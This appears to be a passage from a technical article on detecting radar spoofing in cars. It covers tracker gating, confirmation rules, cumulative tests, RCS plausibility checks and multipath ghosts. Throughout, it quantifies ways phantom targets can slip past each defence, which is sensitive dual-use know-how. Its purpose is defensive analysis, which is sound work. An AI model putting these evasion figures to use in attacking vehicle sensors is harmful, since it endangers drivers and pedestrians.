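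The gate widens when detections are missing, as *Lightweight 3D LiDAR-Based UAV Tracking* (2026) notes for a drone tracker. For example, a car radar might have a range error of 0.1 m and a track accurate to 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s, while the object's unknown acceleration has a standard deviation of 3 m/s². A 99% gate on distance alone would then allow an error of 0.36 m after one 0.05 s frame, 1.0 m after half a second and 3.9 m after a full second. An attacker who hides a car for a second could therefore make it reappear almost 4 m from its true position without failing the test.

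The gate also does not delete the detections it rejects. In a typical tracker, such as the one in *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026), a detection that fits no existing track starts a tentative new track. Gating protects the tracks of known objects, but a phantom in an empty lane becomes a candidate for a new object.

If a false detection falls inside the gate together with the real one, the outcome depends on how the tracker assigns detections. *SpoofTrackBench* (Le and Le, 2025), a simulated benchmark for radar tracking of drones, compares two methods. One averages all detections in the gate, weighted by their probability, so a false echo pulls the estimate towards itself. The other gives each track a single detection and chooses the combination with the smallest total mismatch, so it follows a false echo only if that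 echo fits better than the real one.

### Confirmation over several frames

The car can react to a tentative track only after it is confirmed as an object, which usually requires $M$ detections in $N$ successive frames. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) describes this kind of rule as standard and gives three out of four as an example. A stricter rule might require five detections in a row.

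The table compares both rules at 20 frames per second, assuming independent frames and a 2% chance that an unrelated false detection lands in the gate of a tentative track.

| Source of the detections | Three out of four | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom sent in one frame only | Confirmed about once in 850 attempts | Confirmed about once in 6 million attempts |
| Persistent phantom, visible in 90% of frames | Confirmed after 3.4 frames on average (0.17 s) | After 6.9 frames (0.35 s) |
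| Real object, visible in 50% of frames | Confirmed after 8.8 frames on average (0.44 s) | After 62 frames (3.1 s) |

Both rules eliminate nearly all one-frame phantoms. Neither stops a persistent phantom, which passes them sooner than the faint real object does because the phantom's signal is more reliable. Making the rule stricter delays the phantom by less than 0.2 s but delays the real object by 2.7 s.

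The car can't brake for an object until the tracker confirms it. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), braking at 8 m/s² takes 14 m. Waiting for confirmation of the faint object adds 6.6 m on average under the three-out-of-four rule and about 47 m under the five-in-a-row rule. With the stricter rule, the radar would have to start detecting a pedestrian more than 60 m away for the car to stop in time, and a pedestrian may well be too faint at that distance.

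A radar can miss a real object in many frames even if the object isn't extremely faint. *Statistics of Successive Successful Target Detection in Automotive Radar Networks* (Ghatak, 2024) models a target whose radar cross-section fluctuates at random and counts it as tracked only after a run of successive detections. With that fluctuation and no interference, the radar misses the target in half the frames when its average echo is 1.6 dB above the detection threshold. To detect it in 90% of frames, the radar needs an average echo 9.8 dB above the threshold. Ghatak also found that the channel-sharing settings that maximize single detections may not maximize runs, so a radar tuned for single detections may still be slow to confirm objects.

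Natural false detections can persist too. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) shows false vehicle detections that stay beside the road over several frames. Its tracker follows them as objects that may be genuine or false, instead of treating each one as an unrelated error, so it is less likely to assign them to a real car.

### Small errors that add up

A one-frame gate is weak against a small error that always points the same way. Let $e_k$ be the innovation in frame $k$ for one quantity, divided by its standard deviation. If an attack shifts $e_k$ by one standard deviation, a 99% gate rejects only about 6% of the false detections. A cumulative sum test, known as CUSUM, adds the errors up:

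$$G_k = \max(0,\; G_{k-1} + e_k - \kappa)$$

The test raises an alarm when the sum $G_k$ exceeds a threshold $h$. A second sum tracks errors in the other direction. The allowance $\kappa$, often 0.5, pulls the sum back towards zero while the errors are random. With a threshold of 5, the test detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 frames, but it also gives a false alarm about every 23 seconds for each tracked object. A threshold of 10 doubles the delay to about 20 frames, or one second, and cuts false alarms to roughly one an hour per object, which is still one every two minutes on a street with 30 tracked objects.

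A simpler version counts frames. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tests each innovation of a robot's progress against a chi-square threshold. It also flags the robot as stalled if its progress stays too slow for a set number of samples, even when every sample passes the chi-square test.

A cumulative test only detects errors that the filter doesn't absorb. If a false echo drifts away from a car at a steady 1 m/s, a filter that uses distance alone soon includes the drift in its velocity estimate, and the innovations shrink back to zero. The filter can't do this if it also receives a Doppler velocity that contradicts the drift, because no single velocity fits both measurements. The cumulative test is then a slower, more sensitive form of the comparison between Doppler velocity and range rate, and an attacker who makes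 the two agree also passes the cumulative test.

### Following the real target past false echoes

The methods so far commit to one explanation of each detection. A tracker can instead keep several explanations and use later frames to choose between them. *Mitigation of Radar Range Deception Jamming Using Random Finite Sets* (Calatrava, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to range gate pull-off, in which a repeater on or beside the target sends a false echo that slowly moves away from the target.

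In every frame, their tracker branches each hypothesis about the target's position and velocity. One branch assumes that the radar missed the target, and the others each assume that a different detection is the real echo. Every remaining detection $z$ must then be either random clutter or a false echo, with a probability density of

$$c(z\mid x) = w_0\,u(z) + w_1\,\mathcal N(z;\; p + b\,\hat r,\; D)$$

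Here $u$ is uniform over the area, $p$ is the target's position, $\hat r$ is the direction from the radar to the target, and $b$ is how far the false echo lies behind the target. The weights $w_0$ and $w_1$ reflect how common clutter and false echoes are, and $D$ is the spread of the false echo's position. A hypothesis gains weight if it explains all the detections well. With 22 detections and one attack, the number of hypotheses would grow 44-fold in each frame, so the software drops the least likely and keeps at most 100.

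An adaptive version of the tracker estimates $b$ along with the target's motion, while a non-adaptive version assumes $b$ is 70 m, with a wide margin. Calatrava and colleagues compared both with a naive tracker, which accounts for clutter but not attacks, and a clairvoyant one, which is given the source of each detection. They simulated four scenarios 1,000 times each. Each run had 100 steps of 0.5 s, with about 20 clutter detections per step and a position error of 2.2 m. The target flew straight or made three turns at 3 g, with one false echo at a time or several at once. The false echoes pulled away from the target at 0.5 to 5 m/s.

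Both the adaptive and non-adaptive versions stayed close to the clairvoyant tracker, while the false echo pulled the naive tracker off the target. They reduced position error by up to 20 m. After a sharp turn, both recovered within about five steps, or 2.5 s. Without an attack, their error was almost indistinguishable from the theoretical minimum after the first ten steps, so the protection reduced accuracy very little. The adaptive version was clearly better at detecting an ongoing attack. Once the false echo was more than 100 m behind the target, the non-adaptive version's estimated probability of an attack dropped to zero, though by then the echo was too far away to disturb the track.

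These are strong results for the attack they model, but three assumptions limit their use on a car:

- **The false echo is the farther one.** The tracker gives zero weight to hypotheses in which it is nearer. The survey by Calatrava and colleagues also describes range gate pull-in, which moves the false echo towards the radar, and the 2024 paper sets this attack aside as impractical against radars that vary their waveforms. Vennam and colleagues' repeater has already placed phantoms nearer than itself on a 24 GHz FMCW radar. Against that attack, the rule would favour the phantom.
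- **The real echo stays visible.** The simulated radar detected the target in 98% of steps. If the attacker also hides the target, or if it is faint, the false echo may be the only detection for long stretches.
- **Nothing else lies behind the target.** In a queue of traffic, the next car but one appears at nearly the same bearing and a greater distance, exactly where the model places a false echo.

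### Replacing one plausible path with another

Learned detectors can also examine whole sequences of measurements. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* that a model trained on normal sequences accepts any normal sequence, including one from a different journey. An attacker can therefore replace a car's real path with another realistic one without being detected, however large the resulting position error.

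They therefore add a check on whether the readings follow the actual path. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicts the next reading from earlier accepted ones. The check rejects a sensor if the difference between its reading and the prediction is larger than 99.9% of the differences seen in training. In simulations with 50 position sensors on a vehicle's route, this was enough against attackers who did not know about the defense. Even with 40 sensors under attack, the error matched that of an ideal system that used only the unattacked sensors.

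An attacker who knows about the check can place all false readings just inside its limit. Fang and colleagues counter this with a histogram of the differences. If a bin contains too many sensors, the software discards the excess. They also worked out the most harmful attack that still passes, which fills the most damaging bins up to their limits. The table gives the normalized position error in units of $10^{-5}$, with histogram limits decreasing from top to bottom.

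| Defense | No attack | Worst attack on 40 of 50 sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Path check only | 2.25 | 83.4 |
| With histogram, loose limits | 4.15 | 44.7 |
| With histogram, medium limits | 5.24 | 18.6 |
| With histogram, tight limits | 7.14 | 9.33 |

The histogram versions also use a narrower path check, which accepts 80% of normal differences instead of 99.9%. The tightest setting cuts the worst-case error by almost 90% but triples the error when nobody is attacking, because it discards many good readings. Few studies of such defenses calculate the worst case against an informed attacker.

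A car with one forward radar can't use the histogram, which needs many sensors that measure the same thing. It can use only the path check, whose prediction comes from the same radar that the attacker controls. In the simulation, readings from ten sensors that the attacker didn't control kept correcting the prediction. With a single sensor, an attacker can shift each reading slightly and so gradually shift the prediction too.

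### Smooth attacks and jumping cars

Pull-off attacks can produce smooth motion, which weakens tests that rely on attackers being unable to do so. Calatrava and colleagues note that a false echo that jumps at random needs many transmissions and precise timing to threaten a tracker, and still doesn't move like a real target. A steadily growing delay is easier to produce and more convincing. Komissarov's phantoms braked and accelerated with matching distance and velocity, which shows that an independent transmitter can also produce smooth motion.

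Timing errors make some phantoms jump between frames. Hunt and colleagues placed 90% of their phantoms within 1.09 m of the intended distance, about three times the 0.36 m gate in the example above. The gate would reject many of these detections if most of the error changed from frame to frame, but hardly any if most of it was a constant offset. The 90% figure doesn't show how much of the error was constant.

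The detected position of a real car also jumps between frames, sometimes by a metre, when the car's strongest reflecting point changes. A tracking gate narrow enough to reject a slightly unsteady phantom would therefore break the tracks of real vehicles.

### Sudden appearance

A birth test flags an object that appears in an area the sensor has just measured as empty. A real object has to enter that area from somewhere, such as the edge of the field of view or behind a parked van. If the nearest hiding place is 3 m away, an object that appears within one 0.05 s frame would have had to move at 60 m/s.

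The best measurements of consistency checks over successive frames come from lidar. You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, used a network to predict from past frames what should occupy each patch of ground. Their check flags a newly detected object if most of the patches under it were predicted to be empty or to hold something else. It caught 98% of spoofed cars placed 5–8 m ahead, but only 47–57% of spoofed pedestrians, depending on the object detector.

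*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses the raw points instead of finished detections. It moves the points from ten past frames to where they should be now, groups them with the new points and flags any group with no old points. This caught 97% of false cars and 95% of false pedestrians, with false alarms in 4.5% of clean frames. The check by You and colleagues raised false alarms in about 20% in the same comparison. At ten frames per second, 4.5% is still a false alarm roughly every two seconds. The computation took 2.1 s, far too long for emergency braking, and a faster setting that took 0.7 s lost some accuracy.

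Both studies inject false objects into single frames only. You et al. assume an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, but that knowledge is of little use to an attacker who can't make the object appear in earlier frames too. A false object that enters at the far edge of the radar's view and drives closer has a history of earlier detections.

Birth tests are harder with radar because an empty cell often means only that the radar missed an object. If the radar detects an object in half the frames, it misses that object five frames in a row 3% of the time. Fading causes longer gaps, when the direct echo and one reflected off the road cancel each other out. Occlusion causes the most dangerous mistakes, because a birth test can flag a child who steps out from between parked cars and so appears suddenly at close range. A safe birth test would flag an object only if the radar had a clear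 view of the spot earlier and would very probably have detected the object there.

### Impossible acceleration

Tyres limit most cars to about 10 m/s² when braking, so a faster change of velocity looks suspicious. Acceleration calculated from three successive distances is too inaccurate for this check, since a range error of 0.1 m at 0.05 s intervals produces an acceleration error of 98 m/s². Two successive Doppler velocity measurements with an error of 0.1 m/s give the acceleration to within 2.8 m/s², and a line fitted through ten gives it to within 0.22 m/s².

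However, the radar measures only the speed along the line of sight, which can change quickly even if the object isn't accelerating. The apparent acceleration is $v_\perp^2/r$ for an object at distance $r$ with sideways speed $v_\perp$. When a car passes a post 3 m to its side at 30 m/s, the post seems to slow down at 8 m/s² from 10 m away and at 65 m/s² from 5 m away. Correcting for this requires the bearing, which small radars measure poorly. A velocity that wraps around the radar's 25 m/s ambiguity interval looks like an acceleration of 500 m/s². A vehicle that has just hit another one does exceed the acceleration limit, so a strict test could reject it when the car behind needs to brake.

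### Sudden disappearance

When an object disappears from open road, the cause may be a removal attack. The object may also have driven behind a lorry or left the radar's view, the two explanations that *Multi-Object Tracking with Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives for a missing detection, or its echo may have faded. How many missed frames should count as suspicious depends on how reliably the radar detected the object before. Two misses in a row have a probability of 1% for an object detected in 90% of frames, but for one detected in half the frames, it takes seven misses in a row to get below 1%.

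Trackers bridge such gaps by moving the object along its predicted path. The roadside tracker in *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* keeps a track for about 5 s without a detection. If a car used that setting with the three-out-of-four rule, an attacker could create a phantom in three frames, switch off the transmitter and leave the phantom in the tracker for about another 5 s. Deleting tracks after a few missed frames would remove the phantom sooner, but it would also remove a real car that an attacker hid for those few frames.

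A disappearance test also requires an existing track. You et al. expect their method to detect an abrupt disappearance but not an object that stays hidden throughout the car's approach. If the attack starts before the radar first detects the object, no track breaks off, and the sequence of frames contains no sign that an object is missing.

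## Echo strength and radar cross-section as a test

A phantom passes every check on its motion if it moves smoothly, persists from frame to frame and has a matching Doppler velocity. But its signal must also be about as strong as the echo of a real object at the same distance. To test this, a defender needs to know how an echo weakens with distance and how strongly real road users reflect radar.

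### The radar equation

A radar transmits power $P_t$ through an antenna with gain $G$, the factor by which the antenna concentrates power in one direction. The European standards body ETSI derives the strength of the echo in three steps in ETSI's *Short Range Devices (SRD) and Ultra Wide Band (UWB)* (2023):

1. At distance $R$ the power has spread over a sphere of area $4\pi R^2$, so each square metre receives $P_tG/(4\pi R^2)$.
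2. The object intercepts the power that falls on an area $\sigma$, its RCS, and scatters it equally in all directions. On the way back the power spreads over a second sphere of area $4\pi R^2$.
3. The antenna collects what arrives on its effective area, $G\lambda^2/(4\pi)$.

Multiplying these factors gives the radar equation:

$$P_r = \frac{P_tG}{4\pi R^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{4\pi R^2}\cdot\frac{G\lambda^2}{4\pi} = \frac{P_tG^2\lambda^2\sigma}{(4\pi)^3R^4}$$

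Because of the fourth power, doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth, a loss of $40\log_{10}2 = 12$ dB.

Real objects don't scatter equally in all directions, so RCS is a poor measure of physical size. By ETSI's formula, a metal corner made of three triangular plates with 10 cm edges has an RCS of 28 m² (14 dBsm) at 77 GHz, as large as that of many cars.

To find the RCS, the radar solves the equation for $\sigma$, using the distance $r$ that it has measured:

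$$\hat\sigma = \frac{(4\pi)^3\,r^4\,P_r}{P_tG^2\lambda^2}$$

*DeepHybrid* (Cozma, Morgan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a 76.5 GHz prototype radar infers RCS from echo strength by correcting for distance and for the antenna gain in each reflection's direction. The inferred RCS scales with the fourth power of the distance, so an attacker who falsifies the distance also changes the inferred RCS.

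### How false signals depend on distance

An independent transmitter's signal spreads over only one sphere. If it radiates power $P_a$ through an antenna with gain $G_a$ from a distance $d$, the radar receives

$$P_r = \frac{P_aG_a}{4\pi d^2}\cdot\frac{G\lambda^2}{4\pi}$$

and doubling the distance costs only 6 dB. Ghatak uses the same relation in a more general form for traffic: echoes fall as $R^{-2\alpha}$ and the direct signals of other radars as $R^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha = 2$ in free space.

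A repeater with constant gain, by contrast, returns a signal that obeys the fourth-power law, just like an echo, because the radar's signal weakens on its way to the device and again on its way back. The device has its own RCS, $\sigma_{dev}$, which depends on the wavelength and on the gain of its antennas and amplifier. Lazaro, Porcel and colleagues (2022), in *Spoofing Attacks on FMCW Radars with Low-Cost Backscatter Tags*, estimated an RCS of 13.6 dBsm for their 24 GHz device, comparable with that of a car.

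| Source of the signal | Received power | RCS that the radar infers |
|---|---|---|
| Real object at distance $r$ | falls as $r^{-4}$ | $\sigma$ |
| Repeater with constant gain | falls as $d^{-4}$ | $\sigma_{dev}\,(r/d)^4$ |
| Transmitter with constant power | falls as $d^{-2}$ | $4\pi\,\dfrac{P_aG_a}{P_tG}\cdot\dfrac{r^4}{d^2}$ |

If a transmitter at distance $d$ radiates as strongly as the radar and places its phantom at its own position, the inferred RCS is $4\pi d^2$, which is 45 dBsm at 50 m and 31 dBsm at 10 m. Both values are far too high for a car, and the 14 dB drop is also suspicious because a real object's RCS should stay roughly constant as the radar approaches. If the transmitter is instead in a car that stays the same distance ahead while the phantom comes closer, the inferred RCS falls by 12 dB every time the phantom's distance halves.

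The test catches attackers who transmit at constant power, but it does not force attackers to use expensive equipment, because a transmitter imitating a 10 dBsm car at 50 m has to radiate 35 dB less power than the radar.

### A device at 35 m and a phantom at 10 m

Suppose a repeater 35 m away imitates an object at 10 m with the same RCS as the device itself. A real object at 10 m would return an echo stronger than the repeater's unaltered signal by

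$$40\log_{10}\frac{35}{10} = 21.8\ \text{dB}$$

or a factor of 150, so the device must add about 22 dB of gain. If it adds nothing, the radar infers an RCS 21.8 dB too low. A device with the 10 dBsm of a typical car would appear as an object of −11.8 dBsm, which is close to the average for a child. Vennam and colleagues point out that a radar could discard such a phantom as an outlier, which is why their repeater adjusts its gain.

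The inferred RCS also changes during the approach. If the phantom always appears 25 m nearer than the same device, the radar infers:

| Distance of the device | Distance of the phantom | Inferred RCS |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | 1.6 dBsm |
| 45 m | 20 m | −4.1 dBsm |
| 35 m | 10 m | −11.8 dBsm |
| 30 m | 5 m | −21.1 dBsm |

Small displacements are hard to detect because a phantom 10% farther away than the device raises the inferred radar cross-section by only 1.7 dB. A range gate pull-off attack, which starts on top of the real echo, therefore looks normal in its first moments. Even a large displacement may give plausible values. The device that Lazaro and colleagues built creates phantoms in pairs, one nearer than itself and one farther away. In one of their simulations, the device stood at 10 m and the phantoms appeared at 5 and 15 m. With the device's estimated cross-section of 13.6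 dBsm, the radar would infer 1.6 dBsm for the near phantom and 20.6 dBsm for the far one. Real cars produce both values, even though they differ by 19 dB.

### Measured values for road users

ETSI lists average radar cross-sections for people at 76–81 GHz. Buller, Lundin and colleagues, in *Evaluation of 3D Surrogate Vehicles for Automotive Safety Tests*, measured a Volvo S60 from all sides at 76.5 GHz and other cars at 28 and 94 GHz. Lazaro and colleagues collected typical values at 24 GHz, and *Path-Specific Geometric-Stochastic Channel Model for Scattering from ISAC Targets* (2026) gives means at 28 GHz.

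| Object | RCS | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | −7.1 to −5.4 dBsm on average | 76–81 GHz |
| Child | −11.4 dBsm on average | 76–81 GHz |
| Foot or leg | −15 dBsm on average | 76–81 GHz |
| Car, all viewing angles | mostly −20 to 20 dBsm | 28, 76.5 and 94 GHz |
| Motorcycle | 5 to 8 dBsm | 24 GHz |
| Sedan, SUV and van | 10.0, 13.4 and 20.9 dBsm on average | 28 GHz |

Radar cross-section values for people probably carry over between frequency bands better than those for vehicles. A European Commission laboratory measured humans and test dummies at 24 and 77 GHz in 2012, and the Joint Research Centre's *Radar Cross Section Measurements of Pedestrian Dummies and Humans* (2013) reports very similar averages in both bands. Height had a significant effect, especially at 77 GHz, while clothing had little effect unless it was very thick.

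Measured RCS also depends on the method. The 28 GHz study found −1.4 to 1.6 dBsm for three people between 1.60 and 1.85 m tall, several decibels above ETSI's averages for adults. Buller and colleagues say their values are not true far-field RCS. At 76.5 GHz their beam was 0.79 m wide at the car, so it never illuminated the whole vehicle. A defender would therefore have to measure the expected values with the same type of radar that runs the check.

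A range of 40 dB for one kind of object means that its echo power can vary by a factor of 10,000. A radar cross-section of −6 dBsm may come from an adult or from a car seen at an oblique angle.

### Why a single reading is weak evidence

A car has many reflecting points, and their echoes add up as waves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified RCS Modeling of Typical Targets for 3GPP ISAC Channel Standardization*, write the total as

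$$\sigma = \left|\sum_i \sqrt{\sigma_i}\,e^{j\phi_i}\right|^2$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the RCS of one part and $\phi_i$ the phase of its echo. Two equal reflectors in phase return four times the power of one, and in opposite phase they cancel. If they sit 1.5 m apart on the rear of a car, a turn of 0.04 degrees is enough to go from one extreme to the other at 77 GHz. For a radar 50 m behind, that is a sideways movement of about 3 cm.

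Besides this rapid flicker, the average echo strength changes with the viewing angle. Buller and colleagues found strong reflections from the flat sides of cars and weak ones at oblique angles. People reflect much more evenly in all directions.

Engineers often describe the flicker with the Swerling I model, in which RCS follows an exponential distribution around its mean $\bar\sigma$:

$$P(\sigma < x) = 1-e^{-x/\bar\sigma}$$

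One reading in a hundred is then at least 20 dB below the mean. A genuine car would appear 21.8 dB too faint, like the phantom at 10 m, about once in 150 readings. Measured data often contain more extreme values than this model predicts. According to *Highly accurate closed-form approximation for the probability of detection* (2020), log-normal and Weibull distributions fit such data very well because of their longer tails. According to the same paper, using a statistical model does not make the RCS itself random. If the viewing angle hardly changes, a real car may stay faint for many frames in a row, and averaging those frames doesn't help.

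Part of the signal bounces off the road surface, which adds a second path. For a radar at height $h_1$ and a reflecting point at height $h_2$, this path is longer than the direct one by about $2h_1h_2/R$. The bounce also reverses the phase, so the two paths interfere destructively when the extra length is a whole number of wavelengths. With heights of 0.5 and 0.6 m, this happens at about 77, 51 and 38 m, among other distances. If the reflected wave has half the amplitude of the direct one, the echo varies between 12 dB below and 7 dB above its free-space strength. A one-way signal undergoes the interference only once, so it varies half as much in decibels. For tall vehicles, the effect partly averages out because their reflecting points lie at different heights.

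Partial occlusion hides some of the reflecting points. The Volvo reflected less at a height of 1.1 m than at 0.6 m, probably because it has more glass higher up. A car whose lower half is hidden behind another may therefore look unusually faint. A pedestrian with only a leg visible to the radar would measure about −15 dBsm instead of −6 dBsm.

### Testing the level, the trend and the class

An absolute-level test rejects any detection whose inferred RCS is impossible for a road user. It would have to accept everything from roughly −25 to 30 dBsm to keep both children with faint echoes and large vans. It would catch the transmitter that radiates as strongly as the radar, but it would accept every phantom in the table for the constant-gain repeater.

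A trend test fits a line to received power against the logarithm of distance and compares the slope with 12 dB per doubling. The object doesn't have to be identified, because a constant RCS shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. But the test needs a long approach. Suppose the radar gets 20 independent readings, evenly spaced on a logarithmic distance scale, with the 5.6 dB scatter of the Swerling I model. Between 40 and 20 m, the slope has a standard error of 4.1 dB per doubling, while the expected slopes for real objects and constant-power transmitters differ by only 6 dB per doubling. With a threshold of 9 dB per doubling, the test would reject about 23% of real objects and accept about 23% of transmitters. Between 80 and 10 m, both error rates drop to 1–2%, but at a closing speed of 20 m/s, that approach takes 3.5 seconds and ends half a second before impact.

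Some real objects also break the fourth-power law, which assumes that the radar is far away compared with the object's size. Microcontroller Tips' *Improved estimation of automotive radar signal strength FAQ* gives the example of a delivery truck with a rear 2 m wide and 3 m high. If the rear were a perfect mirror, its RCS at 77 GHz would be 75 dBsm, but the radar would have to be several kilometres away to measure that. Close up, the signal behaves as if it came from the radar's mirror image at twice the distance, and ETSI's formula for flat surfaces gives a loss of only 6 dB per doubling. The inferred RCS would be 31 dBsm at 20 m and 25 dBsm at 10 m, the same slope as for a constant-power transmitter. Real truck doors have hinges, bars and gaps, so their slope probably lies in between, but a strict trend test could still reject a large obstacle directly ahead.

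An attacker who adjusts the power only has to get it roughly right. An error of 10% in a repeater's estimate of its own distance changes the inferred RCS by 1.7 dB, far less than the natural fluctuation. A phantom could still be detectable because its echo fluctuates too little, since a single device lacks a car's many reflecting points. Buller and colleagues offer some evidence for this from a soft dummy car built for crash tests. For echoes from behind at 28 GHz, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of echo strength was 0.06 to 0.12 between pairs of real cars, but 0.15 to 0.24 between the dummy and real cars, because the dummy produced too few weak echoes. Finding a gap of 0.2 takes at least 46 independent readings at the usual 5% significance level, ideally from many angles, but a car that follows another in the same lane sees it from only one. Echoes from some genuine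 objects, such as a metal post, also fluctuate little, and an attacker could vary the gain on purpose.

**Agreement with the predicted class** allows a narrower gate. After a classifier uses shape and motion to label an object a pedestrian, the check tests whether the object's RCS is plausible for a pedestrian. *A Comprehensive Survey of 3GPP Release 19 ISAC Channel Modeling* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-network standards, models human RCS with a log-normal spread of 3.94 dB. If the same spread applied at 77 GHz around an average of −6 dBsm, a gate that accepts 99% of readings from adults would run from about −16 to 4 dBsm. It would reject a phantom pedestrian with an echo as strong as a car's, but also about 11% of readings from children. For cars, the gate would have to be so wide that it would exclude little, unless the software also knew the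 viewing angle.

### Radar cross-section as a network input

Many classifiers already receive RCS as an input. Cozma and colleagues measured how much it helps to classify cars, pedestrian dummies, two-wheeler dummies and objects that a car can safely drive over. Their network reached a mean accuracy of 84.2% from the radar spectrum alone and 89.9% when it also received the RCS of each reflection. Accuracy rose from 65% to 77% for two-wheelers and from 80.4% to 87.4% for pedestrians. RCS alone gave only 61.4%. One reason may be that the objects safe to drive over included corner reflectors, which can be as bright as a car.

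The network still cannot flag an implausible combination of shape and RCS. It learned from genuine objects which values go with which class, and it has to assign every input to one of four classes. Given a car-shaped phantom of −12 dBsm, it might choose "pedestrian", and the vehicle would brake, or "safe to drive over", and the attack would fail without anyone noticing.

RCS gives an attacker another way to influence the network's output. Ulrich and colleagues attribute their network's success with cars to the cars' size and high RCS, and report that it often confused pedestrians and cyclists with each other and with harmless objects. A change in echo strength could matter most for these borderline cases. Both networks combine the reflections by keeping only the largest value of each learned feature, so one added reflection with an unusual RCS could replace the values of several features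 at once, although neither study tested attacks.

A separate class check works best if the classifier has not seen the RCS. Otherwise, an attacker who raises the echo strength may also push the classifier towards the class that fits it, and the class and the RCS will then agree because of the attack. In the experiment by Cozma and colleagues, leaving RCS out would lower accuracy by 5.7 points. A designer could avoid this loss by running one network with RCS and one without, and treating a disagreement as a warning. The two networks would also disagree on many genuine two-wheelers, since RCS changes the answer most often for those objects.

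## Telling multipath ghosts from phantom targets

Multipath causes false detections in ordinary traffic, so a detection where there is no object doesn't prove that someone is attacking the radar. Kopp, Kellner and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Clutter in Radar Data*, analysed 4.3 hours of ordinary driving recorded with four 77 GHz radars and classed 5.6% of the 119 million detections as clutter. That is about 430 false detections per second, many of them from multipath, so an attack alarm that went off for each one would be useless.

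The literature uses the word "ghost" for both kinds of false detection, which makes the distinction harder. *BlueFMCW* (2020) uses "ghost object" for a false detection caused by a spoofing device or another car's radar, while papers on multipath use "ghost" for one caused by a natural reflection.

### Where reflections place a ghost

At a wavelength of 4 mm, many surfaces are smooth enough to act as mirrors. Suppose an object at position $A$ moves with velocity $v$ near a straight wall that passes through point $B$ and has unit normal $u$. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multipath Extended Target Tracking with Labeled Random Finite Sets*, give the position and velocity of its mirror image as

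$$A' = A - 2\big((A-B)\cdot u\big)u, \qquad v' = v - 2(v\cdot u)u$$

The signal can bounce off the wall on its way out, on its way back, or both times. For example, take a car 20 m straight ahead that the radar approaches at 5 m/s, with a wall parallel to the road 7.5 m to the side:

| Path of the signal | Bearing | Distance | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, car, radar (the real echo) | 0° | 20 m | 5 m/s |
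| Radar, wall, car, radar | 0° | 22.5 m | 4.5 m/s |
| Radar, car, wall, radar | 37° | 22.5 m | 4.5 m/s |
| Radar, wall, car, wall, radar | 37° | 25 m | 4 m/s |

The three-bounce path puts a ghost exactly at the target's mirror image. Each two-bounce path takes the detour in only one direction, so its ghost's distance and speed are the averages of those of the real echo and the mirror image. The ghost's bearing depends on where the last bounce happens.

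Ghosts can also form without a wall. Kopp, Kellner and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data*, describe signals that bounce around under a vehicle, most often a truck. This lengthens the path but hardly changes the velocity, so the ghost appears behind the vehicle. Signals can also bounce back and forth between another vehicle and the radar's own car. If the signal hits the radar's own car $n$ times on the way, the ghost's distance and relative velocity are

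$$d_{ghost} \approx (n+1)\,d, \qquad v_{ghost} \approx (n+1)\,v$$

Suppose a car is 15 m ahead and closing at 3 m/s. With one extra bounce, the signal travels 60 m instead of 30 m, and the radar halves this to get a distance of 30 m. Each of the four legs shrinks at 3 m/s, so the ghost closes at 6 m/s. One second later, the car is at 12 m and the ghost is at 24 m.

Such a ghost is usually faint. If the car ahead and the front of the radar's own car each have an RCS of 10 dBsm, the radar equation gives an inferred RCS of about −27 dBsm for a ghost at 30 m. When the car ahead is 5 m away, the ghost at 10 m has an inferred RCS of −8 dBsm, close to the average for a person. Reflections from large flat surfaces lose less power at such short distances than the equation predicts, so real ghosts may be stronger.

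### Why ghosts pass tests of motion

A ghost's delay and phase both depend on the length of its path, so its range rate matches its Doppler velocity, however many times the signal bounces. Mirror reflection off a wall also preserves speed and acceleration, so the ghost of a smoothly moving car moves smoothly. The ghost can persist for as long as the car and the wall stay in view, which is long enough to pass a confirmation rule.

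Two-bounce ghosts distort the car's motion, but often only slightly. If the closing speed in the wall example is 20 m/s, the ghost straight ahead seems to brake at 7.7 m/s² when the car is 10 m away. Its deceleration exceeds 10 m/s², roughly the limit for tyres, only when the car is within about 7 m.

Other ghosts are easier to recognize. According to *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023), many mirror ghosts move inconsistently between frames because the path length changes irregularly. A guardrail between carriageways can also create a ghost of the car ahead on the opposite side, where it appears to be driving the wrong way.

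*Ghost Target Identification by Analysis of the Doppler Distribution in Automotive Scenarios* (2017) proposes comparing a vehicle's orientation with its motion, which the radar estimates from the Doppler velocities of several points on the vehicle. The two should match for a real vehicle but not for a ghost. The mirror formulas suggest that this works only for two-bounce ghosts, since a three-bounce image's orientation and motion are mirrored together and still match.

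Even stationary objects can produce ghosts that appear to move. A radar uses the measured bearing to subtract its own car's motion, but that bearing is wrong for part of a two-bounce path. In the wall example, if the radar's car drives at 20 m/s and the other car is parked, both two-bounce ghosts appear to move at 2 m/s.

### Explaining a detection away

A defender can use this geometry to check whether a suspicious detection is another object's ghost. For repeated bounces, the software needs only the list of detections. It looks for a nearer object at the same bearing whose distance and velocity, multiplied by the same whole number, match the suspicious detection. Wall reflections also require the position and orientation of nearby surfaces. The rule-based filter that Kopp and colleagues built in 2021 tests for them in four steps:

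1. It picks another detection as the possible real object and a point on a known surface as the possible reflection point.
2. It checks that the signal would meet and leave the surface at equal angles.
3. It calculates the length of the path and compares it with the measured distance.
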